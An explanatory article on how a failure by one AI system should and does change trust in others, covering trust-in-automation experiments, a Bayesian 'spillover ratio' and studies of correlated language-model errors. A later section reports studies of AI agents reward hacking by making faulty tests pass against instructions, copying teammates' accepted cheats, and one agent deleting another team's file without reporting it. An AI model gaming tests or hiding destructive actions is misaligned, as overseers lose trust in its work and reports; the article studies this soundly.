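# How one AI system's failure affects trust in other AI systems

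## Trust in one automated system and trust in several

Researchers in the field of trust in automation, which lies between psychology and engineering, study when people rely on machines to do work for them and whether they are right to. Early experiments mostly paired one person with one machine. Many people now use several automated systems, however, and when one makes a mistake they often lose some trust in the others, including those that have made no errors. This can be reasonable, since two systems may share a flaw, but it can also be an overgeneralisation that leads people to give up a tool that works.

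In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on rulings that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports, from a public database, that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, over 800 of them about licensed lawyers. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney, partly for dishonesty about four AI-fabricated cases in a brief (*Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, Court News Ohio, 2026).

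In a hypothetical case, a lawyer checks her chatbot's citations before filing, finds that one of the cases does not exist, and stops using the chatbot for research. That afternoon she has to send a client a contract in Spanish, and she hesitates to use her translation tool, which a different company makes and which she has used for two years without catching an error. Whether her hesitation is reasonable depends on facts she probably does not have, such as whether both products use the same language model.

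### Trust, reliability and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Later experimenters adopted this definition. If the lawyer read Spanish well and meant to redo the translation anyway, she would not depend on it, and the question of trust would hardly arise.

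A system's reliability is the share of occasions on which it does its job correctly, so a translation tool that gets 90 clauses in 100 right has a reliability of 90%. Reliance is a person's behaviour towards the system, in the simplest case using it or not. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain taken from social psychology: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own skill, because a person who trusts the machine fairly well may trust herself more and do the task herself.

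Whether distrust appears to spread from one system to others can depend on whether researchers measure what people say or what they do. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students run the lights in a simulated smart home with four automated rooms. All four worked perfectly at first, then the reliability of one room's automation dropped to 60%. Among students who dealt with a single voice assistant for the whole house, the trust they reported in questionnaires changed for every room, but their use of the automation fell only in the faulty one.

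Surveys of software developers show the same gap between trust and use on a larger scale. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 33% trusted the tools' accuracy and 46% distrusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The share already using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Developers may be using the tools and checking the output, which would be consistent with low trust. Whether or not they do, a fall in stated trust is weak evidence that people have stopped using the tools.

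### What makes trust appropriate

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, which shows how overtrust leads to misuse. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the machine can do, and they distinguish three ways the match can fail.

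Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capability. Resolution is how finely that trust follows differences in capability. Suppose that four tools are 60, 70, 80 and 90% reliable, and that users rate their trust in each on the same scale. A user who rates all four at 75 has the average right but shows no resolution. Another user who rates them at 40, 50, 60 and 70 captures the differences between them exactly but is poorly calibrated, because each rating is 20 points too low.

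A person's trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capability of a particular component, function or mode, and low functional specificity when it reflects the capability of the whole system. The lawyer's chatbot, for example, may draft a clear letter and still produce false citations. It may also be reliable in one mode but not in another. Hicks describes a connector that lets an AI assistant look up real cases in a court database instead of guessing. A person whose trust has temporal specificity adjusts it as conditions change the machine's capability from one moment to the next. Without temporal specificity, trust follows only long-run trends.

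The lawyer's doubt about her translation tool is a failure of specificity only if the two systems are independent, meaning that learning of a fault in the first gives her no information about the reliability of the second. If they are independent, the invented case should not change her estimate of the translation tool's reliability, and any loss of trust is a mistake. But suppose both companies license the same language model, and that model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions. The invented case is then evidence about the translations too, and she would be wrong to trust the tool as much as she did before.

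Systems can also fail independently and still depend on one another for a safe outcome. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant whose subsystems function separately but must all work for the plant to run safely. Once one becomes unreliable, the operator may do well to stop relying on all of them, even though she has learned nothing that should lower her trust in the others.

### How trust in a single system moves

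Distrust of other systems starts with a fall in trust in the one that failed. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured this fall in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 rounds, asked them which of two pictures they had seen. An automated aid recommended an answer each time, and after each round the participants rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. Correct recommendations raised trust from one rating to the next by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on whether the participant's own answers had been right. Wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. On these figures, it takes roughly three good recommendations to make up for one bad one.

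Professionals' trust also changes more after an error than after a correct prediction. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check pills against prescriptions with the help of an image-recognition system. The researchers had lowered the system's accuracy from 98.5% to about 79% so that errors would be common enough to study. The pharmacists' trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an error and 3.0 points after a correct prediction. Each further error changed trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before.

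Both teams call the asymmetry a negativity bias, but a good statistician would show some of it too. Suppose a person keeps a simple tally and has seen a tool succeed 8 times in 10, so she estimates its reliability at 80%. One more success would raise her estimate by 1.8 points, to 9 in 11, while one more failure would lower it by 7.3 points, to 8 in 11. The failure changes her estimate four times as much only because failures are rarer. After 80 successes in 100, another success would add 0.2 points and another failure would subtract 0.8, so her estimate also becomes more stable as she sees more results.

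A tally of right and wrong answers does not fully explain how trust changes. After fifty rounds with a system that is right 79% of the time, one more error should lower a user's estimate of its accuracy by about a point and a half, far less than the pharmacists' average drop. The system's overall accuracy stayed the same throughout, so swings of that size look more like reactions to the latest event than updates to a long record. Yang and colleagues also found that the same wrong advice lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points when it led a participant who had been right into a wrong final answer, but by only 3.7 when the participant ignored it and was right anyway. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, gave 364 people an image classifier that made at most one mistake in 14 images, and report that trust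 depended on the timing and severity of the mistake as well as on accuracy.

Even so, people who watch one machine for long enough can learn roughly how reliable it is. In the picture experiment, different groups worked with aids that were 70, 80 and 90% reliable, and their average trust ratings after the last round were 57, 74 and 82. A trust rating is not a probability, so the closeness of these numbers to the reliability figures means little, but groups with more reliable aids did trust them substantially more. It is harder to learn how reliable several machines are at once without letting the record of one affect trust in another.

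### From one system to several

Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in people who use several automated systems. A person with component-specific trust judges each system on its own record, while a person with system-wide trust treats several systems as one unit, so that a failure in one lowers their trust in all. Lopez and colleagues trace both kinds through earlier experiments. Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant in the 1990s kept their trust specific, but people monitoring simulated aircraft gauges in experiments from 2009 onwards mostly did not. They lost the most trust in the faulty device, but also lost some in the sound ones. The loss of trust in a sound system because of a faulty one beside it is called the pull-down effect.

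Lee and See's account of where trust comes from suggests a mechanism, though they did not set out to explain this effect. People base trust on a machine's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it), and they infer one from another. A record of performance belongs to a single system, but a belief about process may cover every system that seems to work the same way. On this view, the spread of distrust depends heavily on how a person categorizes the failure. If the lawyer sees the invented case as a defect in one product, she has little reason to doubt the translation tool. If she sees it as a sign of how AI produces text, her conclusion covers the translation tool too, whether or not the two products work alike.

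Distrust may spread between automated systems that are closely related or barely related, and findings about one case may not hold for another. The most closely related are parts of one machine, such as a car's adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Next are separate systems that do the same job, such as two drones searching for targets or two chatbots answering legal questions. The least related are systems with different tasks and different makers. In experiments, people generalise more readily from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person, which suggests that distrust can spread even between these systems. However, how related two systems appear is a poor guide to whether they are independent. Two suppliers may have built the car's two features separately, and two apparently unrelated apps may call the same model.

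The labels "system-wide" and "component-specific" are also rather blunt. Lopez and colleagues count any contamination between components as system-wide trust, so a person who loses two points of trust in the sound system falls under the same heading as a person who loses forty. The spillover ratio, which is this reference's own measure, puts a number on the difference:

*spillover ratio = fall in trust in the system that did not fail ÷ fall in trust in the system that did*

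If the lawyer's trust in her chatbot drops from 80 to 40 on a 100-point scale, and her trust in the translation tool drops from 75 to 65, the ratio of the second drop to the first is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Purely component-specific trust gives a ratio of 0. A ratio of 1 means that the system that didn't fail lost as much trust as the one that did, and a negative ratio means that the comparison raised trust in the system that didn't fail.

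When the faulty system loses very little trust, small measurement errors can produce a large ratio. If trust falls by 4 points in the faulty system and 3 in the other, the ratio is 0.75, although hardly any trust has been lost. Trust may also change during an experiment for reasons unrelated to the failure, such as boredom, in which case the falls should be measured against people who saw no failure. The ratio for stated trust can also differ from the ratio for use. The lawyer may rate the translation tool ten points lower but still send every contract through it, which gives a ratio of 0.25 for stated trust and 0 for use.

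A ratio of 0.25 does not by itself show that she is overgeneralising. It is too high if the chatbot and the translation tool are independent, but it may well be too low if both use the model that generated the fictitious case.

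## How much one system's failure should lower trust in another

Whether a spillover ratio of 0.25 is too high depends on what the ratio ought to be. We can calculate that using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, with assumptions about how often systems fail and how closely two of them are linked. The round numbers used here are illustrative and don't describe any real pair of products.

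### One error from one system

Suppose that every AI system is either sound, in which case it gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, or flawed, in which case it is wrong 25% of the time. A user cannot tell which kind she has, but she knows that 80% of systems are sound. Her expected error rate for a new system, A, is an average over the two possibilities:

*0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%*

System A then makes a mistake. If 100 such systems each answered one question, the 80 sound ones would make 4 errors on average and the 20 flawed ones would make 5. Four errors in nine therefore come from sound systems, so the chance that A is sound falls from 80% to 44%. Its expected error rate rises by 7.1 points:

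*0.44 × 5% + 0.56 × 25% = 16.1%*

The size of this jump depends heavily on what share of systems the user first assumes are sound. If that share were 99%, one error would raise A's expected error rate by only 0.8 percentage points, because the user would have good reason to attribute the mistake to bad luck.

### What the error implies about a second system

The user also has a system B, which she has not yet tried. Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause has copied A's state, sound or flawed, to B. The cause might be a language model that both companies license. If there has been no copying, B's state is independent of A's, and B has the usual 80% chance of being sound. A's mistake matters to B only if the shared cause exists, so

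*B's expected error rate = 9% + c × 7.1 points*

At *c* = 0.5 this comes to 12.6%, and at *c* = 0.1 to 9.7%. If trust is expected accuracy, trust in A has fallen by 7.1 points and trust in B by *c* times as much, so the justified spillover ratio is *c*. The lawyer whose ratio was 0.25 is reasoning well if there is a one-in-four chance that a shared cause determined whether both her tools are sound.

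Further errors by A do not change this ratio. Each one raises A's expected error rate, and raises B's by *c* times as much. Once the user is certain that A is flawed, more invented cases from the chatbot raise neither rate. A's expected error rate is then 25% and, at *c* = 0.1, B's is 10.6%.

Engineers who work on backup equipment face a similar problem, because a spare pump is little use if whatever stops the first pump also stops the spare. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, attributes these shared failures to a cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause affect several components. In the lawyer's case, the coupling factor would be the licence that put the same model into both products.

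The nearest engineering equivalent of *c* is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from events that also disable another component. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is generally about 1 to 10% for well-designed backup equipment and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Unlike *c*, the beta factor counts only failures that happen together, and two AI tools with the same flaw may make mistakes on different days and different questions.

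The value of *c* is hard to obtain. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often components fail together. Users of AI are probably in the same position, although researchers have begun to measure how similar different models' errors are. The value also depends on the kind of failure. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) gives the example of an imaginary animal with broken wings, which are comparatively weak evidence about the wings of others of its kind. Similarly, an outage at the chatbot's data centre should hardly affect the lawyer's view of her translation tool. An invented court case is better evidence about other products, since it may come from the way the underlying model produces text.

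### When the second system has its own record

Seeing B answer correctly lowers the odds that it is flawed. A flawed system answers correctly 75% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, so each correct answer multiplies those odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79. After 20 correct answers in a row, the odds are less than a hundredth of what they were. The table gives B's expected error rate at *c* = 0.5.

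| Correct answers from B | If A has never been tried | If A has erred once | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 12.6% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 6.4% | 8.1% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 0.1 |

Direct experience of B should thus almost erase the effect of A's failure, even when there is a 50% chance that the two share a cause. If B had given its 20 correct answers before A made its mistake, the mistake should raise A's expected error rate by about 5 percentage points and B's by about 0.06. The justified ratio would then be roughly 0.01 instead of 0.5. The final estimate for B is the same whether its answers came before or after A's error.

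These have to be answers that the user knows to be correct. If the lawyer reads little Spanish, she would have missed most of her translation tool's errors. Suppose she notices one mistake in five. After 20 translations with no mistake noticed, the tool's expected error rate would be 9.2% if the chatbot had failed once and 7.0% if she had never tried the chatbot, still a difference of 2.2 points. Her hesitation is therefore easier to defend than it seems after two years in which she noticed no errors.

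### How people generalise from one case

People seem to generalise more from a single case when they believe that the things in question are alike. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 psychology students to imagine exploring a little-known island with a new bird called the shreeble, a tribe called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. Depending on their group, the students read about 1, 3 or 20 examples that all had some property, then estimated what percentage of the whole kind would share it.

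After reading about one piece of floridium that conducted electricity, students most commonly estimated that 100% of floridium did. After reading about one brown-skinned member of the tribe, they most commonly estimated that 100% of the tribe was brown-skinned. They were more cautious about obesity in the tribe and about the birds' colour and nesting habits, even after reading about 20 examples. Sample size clearly affected their estimates for obesity, but there was only weak evidence that it affected their estimates for the birds' colour.

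The students' explanations fit this pattern. Of the 46, 31 said that members of a tribe are alike in skin colour, but only 5 said so about obesity. Students' estimates also differed with their beliefs about uniformity. The 6 who thought that birds of one kind share a colour estimated on average that 95% of shreebles were blue, while the 22 who thought colour varies estimated 75%.

Because the students explained each estimate after making it, some may have been justifying a guess. A second experiment by Nisbett and colleagues addressed this problem by changing how uniform a group seemed. They showed 115 University of Michigan students videos of a student making choices, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how many of 100 others had chosen the same. Some participants first listed the most common degree subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the filmed student's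 university, which drew their attention to what its students have in common. These participants generalised more from his choices, mainly when they believed he attended their own university.

People therefore have something like *c* in mind, and others can change it. A user who thinks of AI as a single substance, like floridium, will take one failure as evidence about all AI, while a user who thinks of AI products as a varied population will want more cases first. Calling two products "AI" may encourage the first view, though neither experiment tested that.

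Experience can justify beliefs about how uniform a group is. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a statistical model that learns about individual groups and about how uniform groups tend to be. Its data covered 20 tribes, and everyone within a tribe had the same skin colour. After one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model predicted that about 99% of that tribe would be brown-skinned. A version that could not learn about uniformity predicted 75%. In another test, one marble from each of 64 bags gave the model no information about how uniform the contents of a bag are. Similarly, someone who has used only one AI product has no experience from which to estimate *c*, and has to rely on assumption or on what others say.

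Repeated failures by one product should also lower trust in other products less than failures by several products do. In experiments by Xie, Navarro and Hayes (2020), participants learned that a sample of birds or flowers had a new property. Seeing the same bird again barely changed how far they extended the property to others, but seeing new birds made them extend it more to close relatives and less to distant ones. Fifty invented cases from one chatbot give a lawyer a great deal of evidence about that chatbot, but five from five different chatbots would be better evidence about a sixth.

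### Justified and excessive spread

After system A fails, it is rational for a user to trust system B somewhat less if she knows nothing about B, but very little less if she knows B's record well. She overreacts when the spillover ratio is higher than her evidence supports and underreacts when it is lower.

Whether a drop in trust is excessive depends on what the person could have known. A researcher who programs two aids to fail independently knows that *c* is 0, but a participant who has been told nothing about them does not. If his trust in the sound aid drops after the other one's first mistake, that may be a sensible guess. The drop is harder to defend if it persists after he has watched the sound aid give dozens of correct answers.

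Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, apply a stricter standard. Their 240 participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30, 60 and 90% of the time respectively. Participants who ended one task believing that the assistant was 10 points more accurate began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers call this a departure from rationality because, they argue, a rational user would start afresh with each task. They are right only if *c* is 0, meaning that skill at one task is no evidence of skill at another. In the two-state model, a user who put *c* at 0.3 or 0.4 would carry over this much, and that does not seem unreasonable for three functions of a single assistant.

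*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. A's failure is weak evidence about B when *c* is low and stronger evidence when *c* is high. If this pattern extends to AI failures, people will lose too much trust in systems unrelated to the one that failed and perhaps too little in systems that share its model.

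It is also not an error in itself to let distrust spread further among AI systems than among people. If the lawyer's paralegal had invented the case, the lawyer would have had little reason to doubt a human translator, since the two trained separately and have probably never met. Suppose she puts *c* at 0.1 for two people and 0.5 for two AI tools. With the same error rates as before, one failure should lower her trust in the second person by 0.7 points and in the second tool by 3.6. The difference is a mistake only if AI tools are less alike than she assumes, or if she knows the second tool's record and ignores it.

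### Limits of the calculation

Real systems' error rates vary continuously, and a system can be reliable at one task and poor at another that looks similar. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its likely performance on others. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because the models' abilities do not match what people infer. A single error rate for each system does not show this mismatch.

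The rule that the ratio equals *c* also assumes that a flaw does equal damage in both systems. If a flawed translation tool were wrong only 10% of the time, the justified ratio at *c* = 0.5 would be 0.125. But the rule holds for any starting chance that a system is sound, as long as that chance is the same for both.

A more serious difficulty is that most experiments measure trust with ratings rather than probabilities. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) cites a 1995 definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness depends on the stakes as well as the chance of error. The lawyer might accept a 12.6% error rate in a holiday message but refuse it in a contract. Equal steps on a rating scale also may not represent equal changes in belief, which would distort a ratio between two systems that started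 at different levels.

Trust ratings and probability estimates may depart from Bayes' rule in opposite directions. Biswas and colleagues asked participants for the chance that the assistant's next answer would be correct, and the estimates moved about half as far as the rule required. The pharmacists' ratings of their trust in a pill-recognition system moved much more than a tally of its errors would justify. The tasks and participants differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. A general tendency to under-react or over-react would cancel out of the spillover ratio if it affected trust in both systems equally.

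Whether people use an AI system doesn't directly show how much they trust it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers sometimes overrule an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, because following it would make them look less skilled. The workers act rationally and do not underestimate the algorithm. Someone who abandons a sound tool after another tool's public failure may likewise be protecting their reputation.

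For these reasons, researchers cannot conclude that a measured ratio of, say, 0.4 is too high by comparing it with a justified ratio of 0.3. They can more safely make coarser comparisons, such as whether the ratio shrinks as people gain experience with the second system, and whether it is larger when the two systems visibly share a cause of failure.

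## How alike the failures of different AI systems are

The right value of *c* for two AI products depends on the products, not on what their users believe, so tests of AI systems should help to narrow it down. The results are mixed. Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer to a question, but in one recent test of cheating, the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best.

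### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards: Stanford's HELM, where 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions, and one run by Hugging Face, where 349 models had answered about 12,000. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They excluded correct answers because two good models will agree on those anyway.

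Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face board, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the averages are 0.40 for HELM and 0.34 for Hugging Face.

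On the Hugging Face board, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair of models' agreement, and a shared base architecture added about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two HELM models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors, according to the researchers' regression.

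Faulty test questions may partly explain why the best models appear to make the most similar mistakes, a pattern that would be worrying if real. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had got wrong. On seven, at least 36 models chose the same option, and six of those seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. When the key is wrong, models that agree on a right answer are marked as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often with accurate models. The paper treats such questions as exceptional, so they probably explain only part of the pattern.

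The chance figure is also a rather low standard of comparison. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two students who have never met will often choose the same one. For the same reason, two unrelated models would probably choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both are wrong.

In Kim and colleagues' last dataset, which had no multiple-choice options, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But this counts the human ratings as correct, so an odd human rating would make all the models seem to err together.

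### People whom every system misjudges

A job applicant whom one system wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, unless the other employers' systems reject her too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), a Stanford study, looks for such shared failures by recording each person's outcome from every system. It uses an audit of commercial image, speech and text products, with three products of each type and eleven datasets. If three products each failed 10% of people independently, all three would fail the same person in one case in 1,000. In every setting, the products all failed or all succeeded together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

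Part of the excess presumably comes from hard cases, such as a muffled recording that is difficult for any speech recogniser. If the lawyer wants to know whether a second tool will fail on the same document, she doesn't need to know why the failures coincide. But *c* is about the second tool's general quality, and a failure on an unusually hard document is weak evidence about how either tool handles ordinary ones.

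Kim and colleagues simulated the hiring case with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, in which case the models' shared low rankings of them were correct.

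### How failures come to be shared

The most direct cause of similar failures is a shared base model. Two of the HELM models came from Meta, and one of them handles images and builds on a language model closely related to the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Customers cannot always tell that two models are connected. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer would have learned almost nothing by checking one against the other.

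Models built separately may also learn the same misconception from the same training data. Kim and colleagues did not measure how much the models' training data overlapped, so shared data is only a plausible explanation for the remaining agreement between models from different companies. Out-of-date knowledge is a simpler source of shared errors. If a state changes its voting rules after several companies collect their data, all of their models may give the old rule.

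Products can also depend on the same supplier or tool. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six companies' models on questions about voting. They reached five of them through a single service, OpenRouter. An outage there would have cut off all five at once, but it would not have been evidence about their accuracy. By contrast, a wrong date on a county's website could lead every chatbot that consults the site to give the same wrong answer.

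The last route is direct contact between AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Through such contact, one agent's failure can cause another's.

### Failures that pass between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this route in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks to get round the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test required. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

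Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Teammates worked on the same problem, so part of that gap could exist because cheating was easier on some problems. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. One planted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for another.

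An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating attempts, but 34% of the agents that then saw these attempts in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Shared instructions can therefore also cause agents to fail in the same way, and the person in charge of the agents can change those instructions.

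About 80% of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of these figures describe a failure spreading between systems that shared a base model. The pattern also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two open models from other companies. It did not appear in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so resistance to copying may depend on the setting as well as on who made the model.

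The habit of cheating carried over only weakly outside the conversation in which an agent picked it up. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

A system's good record is less reassuring when the system is in contact with others. Twenty correct answers from system B should almost erase the effect of A's failure on trust in B, but only if B hasn't changed since it gave them. An agent that has behaved well for months may start cheating as soon as it reads that another agent cheated and had its work accepted. The lawyer's chatbot and translation tool don't exchange messages, so this concern doesn't apply to her.

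### Differences in how often systems fail

Models differ widely in how often they cheat when they have no teammate's example to copy. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It lists the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

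Two models from one company can thus differ almost eightfold, and a third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, falls between them at 18.6%. The maker still matters to some extent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is close to Astra, and the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Catching one company's model cheating is therefore some evidence about its other models, though the spread among Google's models suggests it is not very strong.

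*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. AISI counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule, and it regards its rates as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may miss some instances. This result is compatible with the differences described above, since all models may cheat sometimes and some much more than others. A user who already knows that every model cheats sometimes learns nothing about whether B ever cheats from watching A do it, but she may still learn something about how often B does.

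Chatbots also differ in how well they answer questions about voting. De la Fuente and colleagues ran their test in June 2026, with 15 voting questions for each of ten states. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 English answers per model, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers asked each model each question only once. They tested Meta's consumer chatbot by hand and the other five models through developer interfaces, which can lack the safeguards of consumer apps, so some of the differences may not appear in the products voters use. Many of the lower marks were for omissions, and only 12% of all English answers were outdated or false. Error rates also depend on the test. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With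 News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.

De la Fuente and colleagues also found that all six models did worse in Spanish than in English, by 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by more than 20 for three of the others. A voter who discovers that one chatbot is less reliable in Spanish should expect the same of others, even though the first chatbot's overall error rate would be a poor guide to theirs.

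### From these tests to a value of *c*

None of these figures is *c* itself. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and only one question is missed by both. If they give the same wrong answer to it, they agree on 100% of their shared errors, yet an error by one doesn't make an error by the other any more likely. Now suppose they miss the same 10 questions but give different wrong answers to each. Their agreement is 0%, although whenever one is wrong, the other is too.

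Similar error rates are also a poor measure of how alike two systems' failures are. Two unrelated tools may both be wrong 5% of the time by coincidence. If a user already knows both error rates, one more error by the first tool should not change her view of the second.

To estimate *c* directly, researchers would have to sort many systems into sound and flawed and then compare linked pairs. In the two-state model,

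*c = (share of B systems that are flawed when A is flawed − share flawed overall) ÷ (1 − share flawed overall)*

If 20% of legal research tools invented cases, but 60% of those sharing a base model with a tool known to do so did, *c* for that failure and that type of pair would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The tests described here do not provide these shares, so they allow only rough comparisons between kinds of failure, not a value for *c*.

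*c* should be high for a false belief that comes from the base model when two products use that model with few changes. It is probably lower, but above zero, between models from different makers, because their wrong answers coincide more often than chance would explain. The maker's name is only a loose guide to *c* for cheating, and *c* can rise sharply once agents read one another's work. *c* is close to zero for an outage.

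The lawyer's 0.25 would be reasonable if she did not know which models her two tools use. If she learned that they use the same one, she would have reason to raise the figure, though perhaps not to 1. A model that invents court cases when asked for precedents may still translate a contract accurately when given the full text.

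## Laboratory tasks with one faulty aid among several

An experimenter can set *c*, which the lawyer can only guess at for her two tools. In a laboratory task, a programmer decides in advance which automated aid will make mistakes and keeps those mistakes unconnected to the other aids. Researchers can then compare how much people distrust the other aids with how well those aids perform.

In the usual task, a participant watches a screen with several gauges, like those in a cockpit, and each gauge has its own aid. On each trial, the aid reads its gauge and recommends an answer, either "fault" or "no fault". The participant can accept the recommendation, or study the gauge and overrule the aid. One aid is wrong on a fixed share of trials, often 30%, and the others are never wrong. Depending on the experiment, the researchers record how often the participant agrees with each aid, how often she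 checks the gauge herself, how quickly she answers and how much she says she trusts each aid.

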